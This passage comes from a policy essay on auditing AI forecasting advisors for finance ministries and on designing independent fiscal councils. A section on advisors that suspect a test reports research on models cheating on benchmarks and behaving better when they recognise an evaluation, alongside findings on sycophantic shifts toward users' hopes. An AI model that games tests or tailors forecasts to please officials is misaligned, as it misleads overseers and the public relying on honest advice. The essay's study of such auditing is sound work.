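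Miao and colleagues applied the method to the immigration question that 42 human teams had studied. Sixty runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after review. The central 95 percent of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. On average, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the 95 percent confidence interval from a single analysis.

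The most extreme 5 percent of that distribution contained 13.5 percent of the human teams' analyses, and the most extreme 1 percent contained 1.8 percent. The most extreme 5 percent also contained 40 percent of the teams' statistically significant results, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but different methods could explain part of it, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

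An m-value depends on the agents that generate the comparison. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison with another company's model, 93 percent of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, which is reassuring. But if every agent assumes productivity is about to recover, an optimistic forecast will look ordinary. An extreme result can also be the best one if its author noticed something the others missed.

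Gunsilius and colleagues can check whether an agent chose its analysis because of the result, which the m-value doesn't show, by rerunning the agent on random parts of the data. They also use these reruns to correct the reported significance. For example, if the agent picks the same analysis in 30 percent of the parts where the result looks favorable but in only 20 percent of all parts, they base the correction on the ratio, 1.5. The method assumes that nobody changed the request after seeing the data. If an official rewrites the request after an unwelcome answer, rerunning the agent can't reproduce that selection. The method is also harder to apply to growth forecasts, because its mathematics treats observations as independent and one quarter's growth is closely related to the next.

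### How a test can go wrong

The most common mistake may be leaving a hint of the client's preferred forecast in the materials for a blind run. An AI agent reads the whole folder it receives, so a file called "budget_2pct_final" reveals the preference as clearly as an email from the minister. The hint could also be in a data description, the standing instructions or a database that lists the draft budget's growth rate as the "baseline". The database is especially risky because Shapira and colleagues found that models readily adopt answers that appear to come from a lookup tool. An auditor can check for leaks by giving the blind materials to a different AI system and asking which forecast the client would prefer. If its guesses are better than chance, the materials contain a hint. Some tasks should also leave out the fact that the client is a finance ministry, since an advisor can guess that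 most ministries would welcome faster growth.

Another weakness of past tasks is that the model may have memorized the outcomes. If a model trained on text from 2025 has memorized how fast the economy grew in 2024, it will give nearly the same number in blind and informed runs, whatever assumptions the request contains. If the advisor in the invented example had memorized half of the 40 outcomes and gave the same forecasts in both runs on those tasks, a true effect of 0.3 points would appear as 0.15. Its blind forecasts would also look more accurate than they will be in real use. The auditor can use outcomes from after the model's training ended, or disguise the country and rescale its figures.

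An audit with too few tasks can miss a serious bias. With ten tasks instead of 40, the standard error in the invented example would be 0.19 and t only 1.6, so the auditor couldn't rule out chance. More runs of the same tasks would barely help, because most of the variation comes from real differences between tasks. For the same reason, the auditor shouldn't treat 400 pairs of runs on 40 tasks as 400 independent observations.

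Finally, reviewers who see only the final report can miss selection, as they did with the agents given opposing beliefs. Auditors need the full record of each run, including rejected specifications, so they can look for choices that lean one way. In the immigration data, a statistical model used only the choices made in each analysis to compare pairs with one positive and one negative result, and it correctly identified the positive one 92 percent of the time.

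### Advisors that suspect a test

An AI advisor may behave differently if it recognizes a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute, a government body, bases this on pre-release tests of models.

Knowing a test's purpose may affect an agent's behavior more than knowing it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective changed their success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one changed them substantially in the opposite direction. Test results can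 therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

A newer model may change its behavior in response to a weaker cue. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls the work very tentative, and the experiment covers only one task. The line also hints at the test's purpose, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

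For the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little about how those choices changed. None of this research concerns forecasts, but it means that an advisor could ignore the minister's hopes in an obvious test of sycophancy and still follow them when it doesn't think it is being tested.

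Live tasks reduce this risk. An auditor can take a random sample of the ministry's real requests, remove the minister's hopes from a copy of each and run the copies through the same system. The original then serves as the informed run, and the copy looks like any other request. The outcome can't be in the model's memory because it hasn't happened yet, and the auditor can measure the gap between the informed and blind forecasts without waiting for it. To compare blind forecasts with outcomes, the auditor still has to use past tasks or wait several years. Whether the tasks are live or past, the auditor should keep the test's purpose out of the request, the file names and any documents that the advisor can search.

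The auditor can also measure the problem by adding a line about the test's purpose to some of the past tasks. If the advisor is much less biased with the line than without it, its good results on other recognizable tests deserve little trust.

### Setting a standard for passing

The lack of a statistically significant bias is too weak a standard, because a small test will often find none even if the advisor is biased. If the average gap in the invented example had been zero, 40 tasks still couldn't have ruled out a true effect of almost 0.2 points in either direction. The ministry should instead decide beforehand how large a bias it can tolerate and require the test to rule out anything larger. Ruling out 0.1 points would take at least (2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1)² = 144 tasks. That may be worth the effort, because in a five-year budget where taxes are 40 percent of GDP and spending is fixed, an extra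 0.1 points of growth a year lowers the final year's deficit by about 0.2 percent of GDP.

An advisor that meets this standard and still responds to new evidence doesn't noticeably shift its forecasts to suit the kinds of wishes tested. Its forecasts may still be too high because of shared optimism or missing data. Officials can also get a biased forecast from an unbiased advisor. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an official who asks ten times and keeps the highest answer will typically end up with a forecast about 0.6 points above the average.

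The result applies only to the system the auditor tested. The ministry should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or the data sources. It should also repeat the test before each budget, even if it has changed nothing, because a developer may update a model without changing its name. Between full tests, a few live requests each month can give early warning of a change. The auditor should keep some tasks secret and reuse them, so that a difference between two years' results reflects a change in the advisor rather than in the tasks.

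## Setting the mandate: questions, instructions and information

An AI advisor that ignores its principal's hopes can still produce a misleading forecast if the ministry words the question badly or leaves out important figures, and it may produce no forecast if the ministry never asks. Governments have dealt with the same problems for human forecasters through laws that determine who makes the official forecast, what information the forecaster can get, and whether it can report when the finance minister doesn't want it to.

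### Who makes the official forecast

Britain's OBR writes the official forecast and also judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The Netherlands gives these jobs to separate institutions. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, the Dutch forecasting institution, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that the government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but makes its own budget forecast from them. The CPB also makes a budget forecast, which usually differs slightly from the government's. The Council of State then judges the government's plans. If the spending ceiling is 200 and the government is heading for 202, the CPB reports 202 and the Council decides whether to object.

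Belgium also separates forecasting from judging. Its Federal Planning Bureau supplies the economic forecasts for the federal budget, while the High Council of Finance monitors the fiscal rules, according to Alonso and colleagues.

In most countries, the ministry prepares the forecast and an independent body assesses it. In the EU, 25 percent of fiscal councils prepare forecasts and 82 percent assess them, according to the IMF data in Lane's slides. Assessing a forecast takes fewer staff than preparing one, and the ministry remains answerable for its own numbers.

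Van Geest's main argument for an independent forecaster is that it is less tempted to be optimistic, but it also gets blamed for unwelcome numbers. She led an external review of the OBR and noticed that the press tends to describe it as leaving the chancellor no options, although the government chose both the fiscal rule and the budget. The chancellor can also reject the OBR's forecast, explain why and present another. Chote told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that only two fiscal councils in the world make forecasts that bind the government, and the OBR is not one of them.

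It matters which forecasts the independent body is responsible for. Chote doesn't expect the OBR to forecast growth better than anyone else, because all forecasters use much the same public information. In his view, Britain's overoptimistic deficit forecasts before the financial crisis came mainly from judgments about tax revenue, especially corporation tax from financial firms. If a ministry accepts an independent growth forecast but keeps control of the revenue forecast, it may therefore do less to prevent overoptimism than if it had made the revenue forecast independent instead.

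### Panels and averages

Chile relies on panels of experts instead of its finance ministry to estimate two numbers that the government would be especially tempted to inflate. Its fiscal rule sets a target for the structural balance, and the government may run a larger deficit only if output is below its long-run trend or the price of copper is below its ten-year trend. An inflated estimate of either trend would let the government spend more. According to Frankel, one panel estimates the output trend and another estimates the copper trend in the middle of each year. The ministry discards the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, so one eccentric or compliant expert can't move the result much.

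Chile's panels supply inputs, but the ministry's Budget Office does the calculation. Since 2019 an autonomous fiscal council has observed the panels and reviewed the calculations, and it can recommend changes to the method. Frankel's favorable evidence on Chile's forecasts ends in 2009, so it covers the panels only before this council began observing them.

Canada's finance department surveys about a dozen private-sector economists and bases its budget on their average growth forecast. This is cheap and keeps the minister from choosing the growth rate, but the budget will reflect any optimism the economists share. The benchmark test can't reveal much here, because the official forecast is designed to almost match the private average. The department also converts the growth forecast into a revenue forecast itself. Parliament has a separate check on that step, because the Parliamentary Budget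 Office prepares forecasts and can set its own work plan.

### Getting the information

Chote's main objection to the assessor model is that an assessor may struggle to get information that a producer receives routinely. The OBR works on its forecast in private with the Treasury while ministers are still deciding on the budget. The Treasury can't finish the budget without the forecast, so it has a reason to send the data. An assessor uses the data to criticize a finished forecast, so a ministry can gain by sending it late. Chote says that in other countries this has caused more friction between ministers and the forecaster.

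The IMF data are more encouraging. If 86 percent of EU councils have adequate access to information and only 25 percent prepare forecasts, then at least 61 percent have access without preparing forecasts, which is about four-fifths of the councils that don't prepare them. But the IMF records the access that the law provides, and Chote is describing what happens when someone asks for information.

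British law gives the OBR a "right of access (at any reasonable time) to all Government information" that it reasonably needs. It can also demand explanations from whoever holds the information, according to the Treasury Committee. Both Chote and his successor, Richard Hughes, relied on the law at times. Other countries specify the procedure. In the Bahamas, the finance ministry has 30 days to answer a written request, which is more than 40 percent of a ten-week budget timetable. Canada's budget office has a right to free and timely access, and has agreed with individual departments on how they would provide it.

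A right to ask for information doesn't help with figures the forecaster doesn't know exist, such as the £10 billion of spending pressures that the Treasury left out in 2024. The ministry should also be required to volunteer such figures.

Too much information can cause a different bias. During each forecast, the Treasury gave the OBR papers on the economic benefits of measures it was considering. Chote doesn't think he received a single paper in ten years in which the Treasury admitted that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. Even if every paper was accurate, the collection would have been one-sided. When the OBR set out in 2022 how it would judge such claims, officials flooded it with proposals. It eventually decided to count only measures that would change GDP by at least 0.1 percent, which cut the number it counted from 19 to six.

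### When nobody asks for a forecast

The OBR normally starts a forecast when the chancellor requests one. On 3 September 2025, for example, the chancellor commissioned a forecast for 26 November, according to the OBR's *Headline news* page. The Treasury has to give ten weeks' notice of a budget, as an MP pointed out at a hearing of the Treasury Committee (2026).

In September 2022 the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without requesting a forecast from the OBR (Wikipedia, *Office for Budget Responsibility*). The OBR had given him a draft when he took office and offered to update it. After the announcement, the pound fell sharply, government borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England bought government bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job within three weeks. Investors might have reacted badly anyway, but without an official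 forecast, neither they nor Parliament had an independent estimate of what the cuts would do to the deficit.

The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 was a response to this episode. Before the government announces permanent tax cuts or spending commitments worth at least 1 percent of GDP in a single year, the Treasury must request an OBR forecast. If it doesn't, the OBR must inform the Treasury Committee and produce a forecast as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the 2022 tax cuts would easily have triggered the rule.

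However, the threshold of one percent of British GDP is roughly £30 billion, twice the government's £15 billion margin under its main fiscal rule. A £20 billion tax cut could therefore wipe out the margin without triggering a forecast. A forecast that arrives weeks after an announcement also can't inform the decision, so the Act works mainly by making it embarrassing to skip the request.

Some fiscal councils have a broader right to report uninvited. Belgium's Planning Bureau and High Council of Finance can both start work on their own initiative, and the Bahamian council can advise the government at any time. This right matters most when a minister expects an unfavorable answer. If the advisor works only on request, as most AI systems do, the minister can easily avoid that answer by not asking.

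### Wording the question for an AI system

A forecast depends on which policies the forecaster has to assume. Frankel describes American politicians who openly planned to extend tax cuts but gave them false expiration dates, so that CBO had to forecast a limited loss of revenue. The OBR had to assume that fuel duty would rise as planned, but it eventually also published what would happen if the duty stayed frozen.

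Chote and Hughes disagree about how far a forecaster should go beyond stated policy. Hughes says departmental spending explained all of the errors in the OBR's recent borrowing forecasts four and five years ahead. He welcomes the OBR's explicit new right to replace the government's spending plans with more realistic figures. Chote thinks this is reasonable for the very near term, but he argues that an independent body risks getting drawn into politics if it predicts what future governments will do further ahead.

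A ministry with an AI advisor can avoid much of this dispute by asking for two forecasts, one that assumes stated policy and one that applies a fixed correction based on past behavior. The second takes very little extra work, and the fixed correction means nobody has to guess what a particular minister will do. In the opening example, the ministry plans to spend 470 billion in year five, and growth of 2 percent gives a deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP. If departments have typically exceeded their five-year plans by 2 percent, spending will be 9.4 billion higher and the deficit will be about 3.4 percent of GDP, which is above the legal cap even with the optimistic growth rate.

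Small differences in wording matter too. "Show how we can comply with the deficit limit" asks for an argument, while "How likely is it that the deficit will exceed 3 percent?" asks for a forecast. The ministry should settle the wording before each budget and let an outside body, such as the fiscal council, approve changes.

### Instructions, data and reporting lines

The ministry's budget office shouldn't write the standing instructions alone, because it has a stake in the answer and may include a description of the minister's priorities. The fiscal council could write them instead, and the ministry could propose changes. The instructions should describe the task, methods and format, and leave out what the government has promised. A general warning against flattery is no substitute for leaving out the promises, since such warnings made some models worse.

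Data access is harder to arrange because the advisor needs detailed budget information but shouldn't see what the minister hopes for. The draft budget contains spending plans that affect the forecast, but it also reveals the growth rate the budget depends on. The ministry can reduce this problem by splitting the work into two stages. The advisor first forecasts growth from economic data alone, and the council records the result. The advisor then gets the tax and spending plans and forecasts the budget. If the plans would change growth, it can revise the first forecast, but it has to report the size of the revision and the reason for it.

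Spending departments should send their figures directly to the system, without the budget office selecting them. An AI system can search far more records than a small council could, so it may find pressures that nobody thought to mention. But it can't assert legal rights when a department refuses to cooperate, so those rights have to belong to a person or institution that can complain to parliament.

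Letting an AI system decide when to contact parliament would invite false alarms, and a ministry could blame the system for any awkward disclosure. A simpler solution is for the council to run the system on fixed dates and whenever the government announces a large measure. The council and the ministry should receive the results at the same time, because if only the ministry gets them, it can quietly shelve an unfavorable forecast and ask again.

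### Drafting, challenging or combining forecasts

An AI system that drafts the official forecast has two advantages. It gets the data as part of the job, and officials who want a different number have to change its draft, which leaves a record. But busy officials may accept obscure assumptions from it that they would have questioned in a colleague's work. In the British forecast of March 2024, obscure assumptions did more damage than the growth forecast.

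A system that challenges the ministry's forecast leaves people in charge of the number but has the same weaknesses as an assessor. It depends on what the ministry shows it, and it may stay close to the official forecast after seeing it. Telling the system to disagree isn't a good remedy. People in Batista and Griffiths' experiment learned less from a contrary chatbot than from random examples, and officials will soon learn to ignore a critic that always objects.

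The ministry can combine the two roles. The AI system makes a complete forecast before seeing the official one from the ministry's economists, then lists the assumptions that explain most of the difference. This resembles the Dutch arrangement, where there are two budget forecasts and people can argue about the gap between them.

Using models from several developers sounds like a way to get a panel of experts, but the models may all make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* models' errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then

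standard deviation of the average error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging several models' forecasts helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because an unexpected recession makes every forecast wrong at once. If five models' errors each have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, averaging would reduce it to 0.67 with independent errors. The ministry can estimate the actual correlation from how much the models disagree. If the gap between any two models' forecasts has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the correlation is 1 − 0.3² ÷ (2 × 1.5²) = 0.98, and averaging five models reduces the standard deviation only to 1.49. Averaging also doesn't remove shared optimism, so if each model's forecasts are 0.5 points too high on average, the panel's will be too.

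Models trained on much the same economic writing probably share many assumptions. Miao and colleagues' m-values changed little when another company's model generated the comparison, which suggests a second developer's model may add little variety. A simple statistical method that follows recent data, like the one Castle and colleagues want the OBR to use for comparison, might be more useful on the panel than a fifth chatbot.

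Several models are more useful than one for detecting motivated optimism, because models differ widely in how far their answers shift toward what users want, as Bhalla and Gligorić found. Suppose five models forecast growth of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.4 percent. The average is 1.64 percent, but dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, as Chile does, gives 1.5 percent. The council can also see that it should investigate the model that forecast 2.4 percent. This works only if the ministry fixes the rule for combining forecasts beforehand, since otherwise an official can choose the highest forecast. It also fails if all five models receive the same hint about the minister's hopes and shift their forecasts in the same direction.

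### What developers promise about honesty

Developers publish their own rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The Spec's five core values include honesty and transparency, which include being truthful about what the model knows and how uncertain it is, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI had also clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A request that assumes 2 percent growth could contain such a premise.

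The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy that closely resembles the standard used to compare blind and informed runs. Under the rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its position just to agree. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

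These rules form a hierarchy. OpenAI sets the outer limits, the developer of an application gives instructions within them, and the user gives instructions within the developer's. A ministry that builds its own advisor on an OpenAI model is the developer. Mowshowitz reports that explicit instructions from users can still override some principles, and that guidelines, the lowest level, are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit instruction. In the February 2025 version, developers and users could override even the rule against misleading the user.

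OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave extra protection to users of OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, by allowing customization there to override only guidelines. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow the same policy but didn't require it. An official using the ministry's custom system may therefore have less protection than a member of the public using ChatGPT.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and this includes white lies. Claude should also give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear. Operators may limit the topics Claude discusses, give it another name and personality, or have it keep some information confidential, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

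However, this standard applies only to sincere statements. Claude may write a persuasive essay or argue one side of a question on request without breaking it. An official can therefore ask for the best case for 2 percent growth, get it without any dishonesty by Claude, and paste it into a budget document without disclosing the request. Both companies' rules also describe how they want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way, as Claude Code's verdicts in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment suggest.

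A ministry therefore needs its own rule on requests for a particular conclusion. The rule should not ban them entirely, because officials have good reasons to ask what the budget would look like with 2 percent growth, or to hear the arguments for a faster recovery. The system should answer such requests with clearly labeled scenarios or arguments, and refuse to present the result as its own forecast. It should refuse openly, so that officials don't mistake a watered-down answer for its best work.

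### A mandate for the ministry

The following mandate is for the ministry in the opening example, whose country has a GDP of 1,000 billion and a deficit limit of 3 percent. "The council" is the country's fiscal council, or its national audit office if it has no council. The mandate does not specify who pays for the system or who can replace it, which matter as much as what it does specify.

1. *Before every budget, the system forecasts growth, revenue, spending and the budget balance for each of the next five years, and gives the probability that the deficit will exceed 3 percent of GDP. The council must approve any change to the questions.* Optimism can hide in the revenue forecast even if the growth forecast is sound, and a stated probability is harder to describe misleadingly than a single number.

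2. *The system makes one forecast based on stated policy and another that corrects for how far past governments departed from their plans.* Otherwise the ministry could meet the limit by promising cuts that nobody expects.

3. *The council writes the standing instructions, which don't mention the government's hopes or promises.* The ministry has a stake in the answer, and even a well-meant description of the minister's priorities can influence it.

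4. *The system forecasts growth before it receives the draft budget, and explains any later revision.* The draft reveals that the ministry needs 2 percent.

5. *Departments send their data directly to the system and report every known spending pressure above 1 billion, as well as the total of smaller ones, whether or not anyone asks. Officials who submit evidence for a new policy must also submit results for similar past policies.* The forecaster can't request figures it doesn't know about, and officials have little reason to volunteer their failures. One billion is 0.1 percent of GDP, which is small enough to catch anything that could decide whether the budget meets the limit.

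6. *Models from at least three developers make separate forecasts, and the median is the system's forecast. Nobody may drop a model after seeing its result.* One compliant model then has little influence, and officials can't shop for a favorable one. The council also compares the median with a simple method based on recent data, because the models may share the same optimism.

7. *Officials may request scenarios and arguments, but the system labels them with the request and shows its own forecast next to them. It openly refuses to present a requested conclusion as its forecast.* This keeps the system useful for planning without letting a persuasive case pass as independent advice.

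8. *The ministry and the council receive every forecast at the same time.* The ministry then can't bury a bad forecast or keep asking until it gets a better one without the council noticing.

9. *The council runs the system on fixed dates, and whenever the government announces measures costing more than 3 billion in any year, even if the ministry objects.* A government could otherwise avoid an unwelcome forecast by not requesting it. With growth of 2 percent, the ministry's margin in year five is a little over 4 billion, so a threshold of 1 percent of GDP, as in Britain, would be too high.

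10. *The minister may base the budget on a different forecast, but must present it as the government's own and explain the difference.* Elected politicians remain responsible for the budget, and parliament can see which numbers came from the minister.

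## Protecting funding, appointments and control of the model

A government that dislikes an advisor's forecasts can weaken or replace the advisor without changing the forecasts themselves. It can cut the advisor's budget, leave its top post empty, dismiss its head, or set up a friendlier body to do the same job. Even a well-written mandate can't prevent this, and a right to publish unwelcome forecasts is of little use to a council with no staff. A ministry can get the same result with an AI advisor by ending a contract or switching to another model.

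### How Hungary replaced its fiscal council

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in November 2008 with protections that looked strong. Kopits (2011), who chaired the council, describes them in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*. The country's president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office nominated the three members, and parliament elected them unanimously. Anyone who had held political office or been active in a party in the previous four years was ineligible. Members had a single nine-year term, longer than two parliaments, and parliament could remove them only for cause.

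The council lasted about two years. The Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and in November its government submitted a budget for 2011. The council judged its medium-term projections grossly optimistic because they assumed too large a boost to the economy from a flat income tax. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request. In December, officially to save money, parliament withdrew all the funding and dismissed the council's members, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*.

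Kopits was a party to this dispute, but the order of events supports his account. Still, the government might have replaced the council even without the criticism, since it also put loyal members of parliament in charge of the audit office and restricted the constitutional court after an unwelcome ruling. Either way, the nine-year terms did not protect the council's members, because parliament could change the law that guaranteed them.

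The government also tried to oust the central bank governor. He kept his job after the European Central Bank objected that removing him would violate the Maastricht Treaty, which no Hungarian majority could amend. Kopits concludes that only EU minimum standards for fiscal councils could have stopped the government, but none existed at the time.

Hungary still has a fiscal council, but the 2010 law gave the job to three unpaid members, and the council lost its own office and most of its tasks. The council now consists of a chair, whom the president appoints for six years, and the heads of the audit office and the central bank. A researcher who records only whether a country has a council would miss this change.

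### Pressure in Canada and the United States

Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, took office in 2008 with much weaker protection, since the government could dismiss him at any time. His early reports, including one on the cost of the war in Afghanistan, embarrassed the government. In 2009 his office received about C$1.8 million instead of the C$2.8 million it had expected, although it later recovered the money. In 2017 Parliament set a seven-year term for the position and allowed appointments only with both chambers' approval and dismissals only at their request.

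These rules don't guarantee that a successor will be ready. When Yves Giroux's term ended in September 2025, the government appointed an interim officer, Jason Jacques, for up to six months. An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please the government. Jacques nevertheless warned within weeks that the government's finances were on an unsustainable path.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has survived repeated attacks with little formal protection. Congressional leaders appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can dismiss the director by a simple resolution. In 2017, after CBO estimated that Republican health bills would leave more than 20 million additional people uninsured, some Republicans tried to abolish its budget analysis division, which had 89 staff. The House rejected the proposal by 309 to 116. In 2025 the White House accused CBO of partisan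 bias over its estimates for the president's tax and spending bill, but CBO kept publishing them. It may be safer because it has many principals. Both parties and both chambers use its estimates, and the president can't dismiss its director.

The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had no such protection from the president. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report that also lowered the figures for the previous two months. He said the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the president did not need its consent to remove her. Her agency produces statistics, not forecasts, but forecasters also need independent statistics, because a government that could inflate the reported outcome could make an optimistic forecast look accurate.

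### How common the protections are

Secure funding seems to be one of the rarest protections. According to Lane's slides, 39 percent of the EU's fiscal councils have funding arrangements lasting more than one year. But the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) found that very few countries have laws to keep their councils' funding stable, and it names three. Malta links its council's budget to inflation, Latvia has to fund a set amount of work, and Portugal can cut the budget only in exceptional circumstances. Both findings can be right, because a government can plan several years of funding without any legal duty to pay it.

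The IMF's data can also make councils look better protected than they are. In the manual by Alonso and colleagues, a separate line in the government's budget is enough to count as a funding safeguard. The manual lists the Bahamian council as legally independent, with a safeguarded budget and the right to choose its own staff. Yet the finance minister appoints all five members, chooses the chair, has to approve any outside experts the council hires, and can start a member's removal on grounds listed in the law. The ministry also provides the council's secretariat.

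Austria makes it harder for a finance minister to punish its Fiscal Advisory Council. The central bank provides the staff and pays the administrative costs. The government appoints six of the 12 voting members, and business and labor organizations appoint the others.

Many fiscal councils would be easy to weaken because they are small. The median EU council has a budget of about €900,000 and 6.5 staff, according to the European Commission. Some can't fill their posts because they have to use civil service pay scales. Slovenian law limits the country's council to four expert staff (Casey 2024, *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates*).

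Terms of office are longer, averaging between four and nine years, but the IMF reports that most councils allow reappointment. Members who want a second term have a reason to avoid offending whoever decides on it. Hungary avoided this problem by limiting members to one term.

In many EU countries the finance ministry also strongly influences nominations. Ireland instead advertises the posts, and a selection committee that includes the council's current chair draws up a shortlist. In Italy, the budget committees of both houses of parliament choose a list of ten candidates by a two-thirds majority, so the governing parties usually need some opposition support.

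### What EU law now requires

In 2024, the EU adopted minimum standards for fiscal councils in Directive 2024/1265 (Council of the European Union, 2024). Fiscal councils may not take instructions from anyone and must have "adequate and stable resources". Governments must use transparent procedures to choose members with relevant experience. Councils must also have timely access to information, be able to speak publicly, and undergo regular outside evaluations. A government that doesn't follow its council's assessment has two months to explain why in public.

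The directive doesn't restrict dismissals, set a minimum term or require multiyear budgets, all of which Hungary's council needed. A government could still replace a critical council with a compliant one, as long as the new members had suitable experience and enough money for their tasks. The rule on resources might have been the best legal argument against Hungary's cut.

The directive also requires a government to act if an independent evaluation finds a significant bias in its macroeconomic forecasts over at least four consecutive years. It doesn't define "significant". If evaluators use the usual statistical test and growth errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the mean error over four years would have to be about 2.4 points to count as significant. A ministry with a steady bias of 0.5 points would almost never reach that. The rule also doesn't cover bias in budget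 forecasts, which the 3 percent deficit limit distorted most.

Governments had until the end of 2025 to put the directive into national law, and many seem to have been late. In a survey that ended in January 2026, 11 councils told the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions that they were satisfied with progress, 12 saw too little and two saw none. Constitutional status makes a council harder to abolish but also harder to improve, as in Slovakia. The Slovak council rests on a constitutional law, and its chair, Ján Tóth, said that amending this law would be the most suitable way to comply, according to the news agency TASR on European Newsroom. An amendment submitted in 2020 had already stalled repeatedly in parliament.

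### Britain's protected posts and unprotected budget

Britain protects the OBR's leaders much better than its funding. The Treasury can't appoint or dismiss any of the three people who run the OBR without the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee. But the OBR has to negotiate for its budget, which comes out of the Treasury's allocation. According to Curtice and colleagues, only four other fiscal councils in OECD countries go through the same budget process as an ordinary department, and none of them writes an official forecast or estimates the cost of policies. The comparable Belgian institution has twice as many staff as the OBR, and the Dutch one has about three times as many.

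Curtice and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and want Parliament to set the OBR's budget. They don't report any case of the Treasury using the budget to punish the OBR. But a small budget can harm an advisor even if nobody intends harm. Curtice and colleagues consider the OBR's limited resources part of the background to the technical mistake that released its November 2025 report early.

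That mistake led the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, to resign on 1 December 2025. The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the committee approved Jonathan Haskel in July 2026. The committee's powers to block a dismissal and veto a nominee didn't prevent the delay, because Hughes resigned and a veto can't force the Treasury to nominate anyone. The committee warned that a future committee could ignore any Treasury request for speed, but that would only make a vacancy longer. A deadline would work better. For example, the right to nominate could pass to the committee if the Treasury named nobody within three months.

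The mistake made the OBR more dependent on the Treasury in another way. On the advice of the government's cybersecurity agency, the Treasury is to publish the OBR's market-sensitive reports for it on the government's website. This may be safer, but it gives the principal control of a system its advisor can't work without.

### The same pressures on an AI advisor

Each way of weakening a fiscal council has an equivalent for an AI advisor:

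| Pressure | On a fiscal council | On an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cut the budget | Threaten not to renew the contract |
| Vacancy | Nominate nobody | Leave a retired model unreplaced |
| Dismissal | Remove the head | Switch to another model |
| Rival | Set up a friendlier body | Buy a second system and quote that one |
| Instructions | Tell members what to conclude | Rewrite the standing instructions or fine-tune the model |

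(To *fine-tune* a model is to train it further on chosen examples.)

A model has no salary to lose, so financial pressure has to work through the company that supplies it. The company's incentive depends on two amounts:

gain from pleasing the ministry = increase in the chance of renewal × value of the contract

expected cost = chance of discovery × loss if someone discovers it

Suppose a contract is worth 10 million, and a more agreeable system raises the chance of renewal from 60 to 80 percent. The company then gains 2 million on average. If a scandal would cost it 50 million in other business, the company still profits on average from pleasing the ministry unless the chance of discovery is above 4 percent.

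A developer with hundreds of millions of users could lose so much by biasing forecasts that one ministry's contract is unlikely to be worth the risk. The incentive to please officials is stronger for a small contractor that builds the ministry's system on another company's model and depends on a few government customers. The contractor can also introduce bias unintentionally if it improves the system using officials' ratings, because this rewards answers they like.

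The ministry can also get a favorable advisor without the supplier's help, by trying several models and choosing the one with the highest growth forecast. Suppose it tries five models whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest forecast will typically be about 0.35 points above the average of the five. In the opening example, that much extra growth a year would lower the year-five deficit by about 0.7 percent of GDP. If the minister's hopes had no effect on any of the forecasts, comparing blind and informed runs of the chosen model would find nothing wrong, because the bias came from the choice of model.

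Fine-tuning gives the ministry even more influence. Training a model on past budget documents can teach it the ministry's optimism along with its methods and style, because many of those documents contain forecasts that were too optimistic. The auditor should therefore test the model again afterward.

### Separate buying and a locked version

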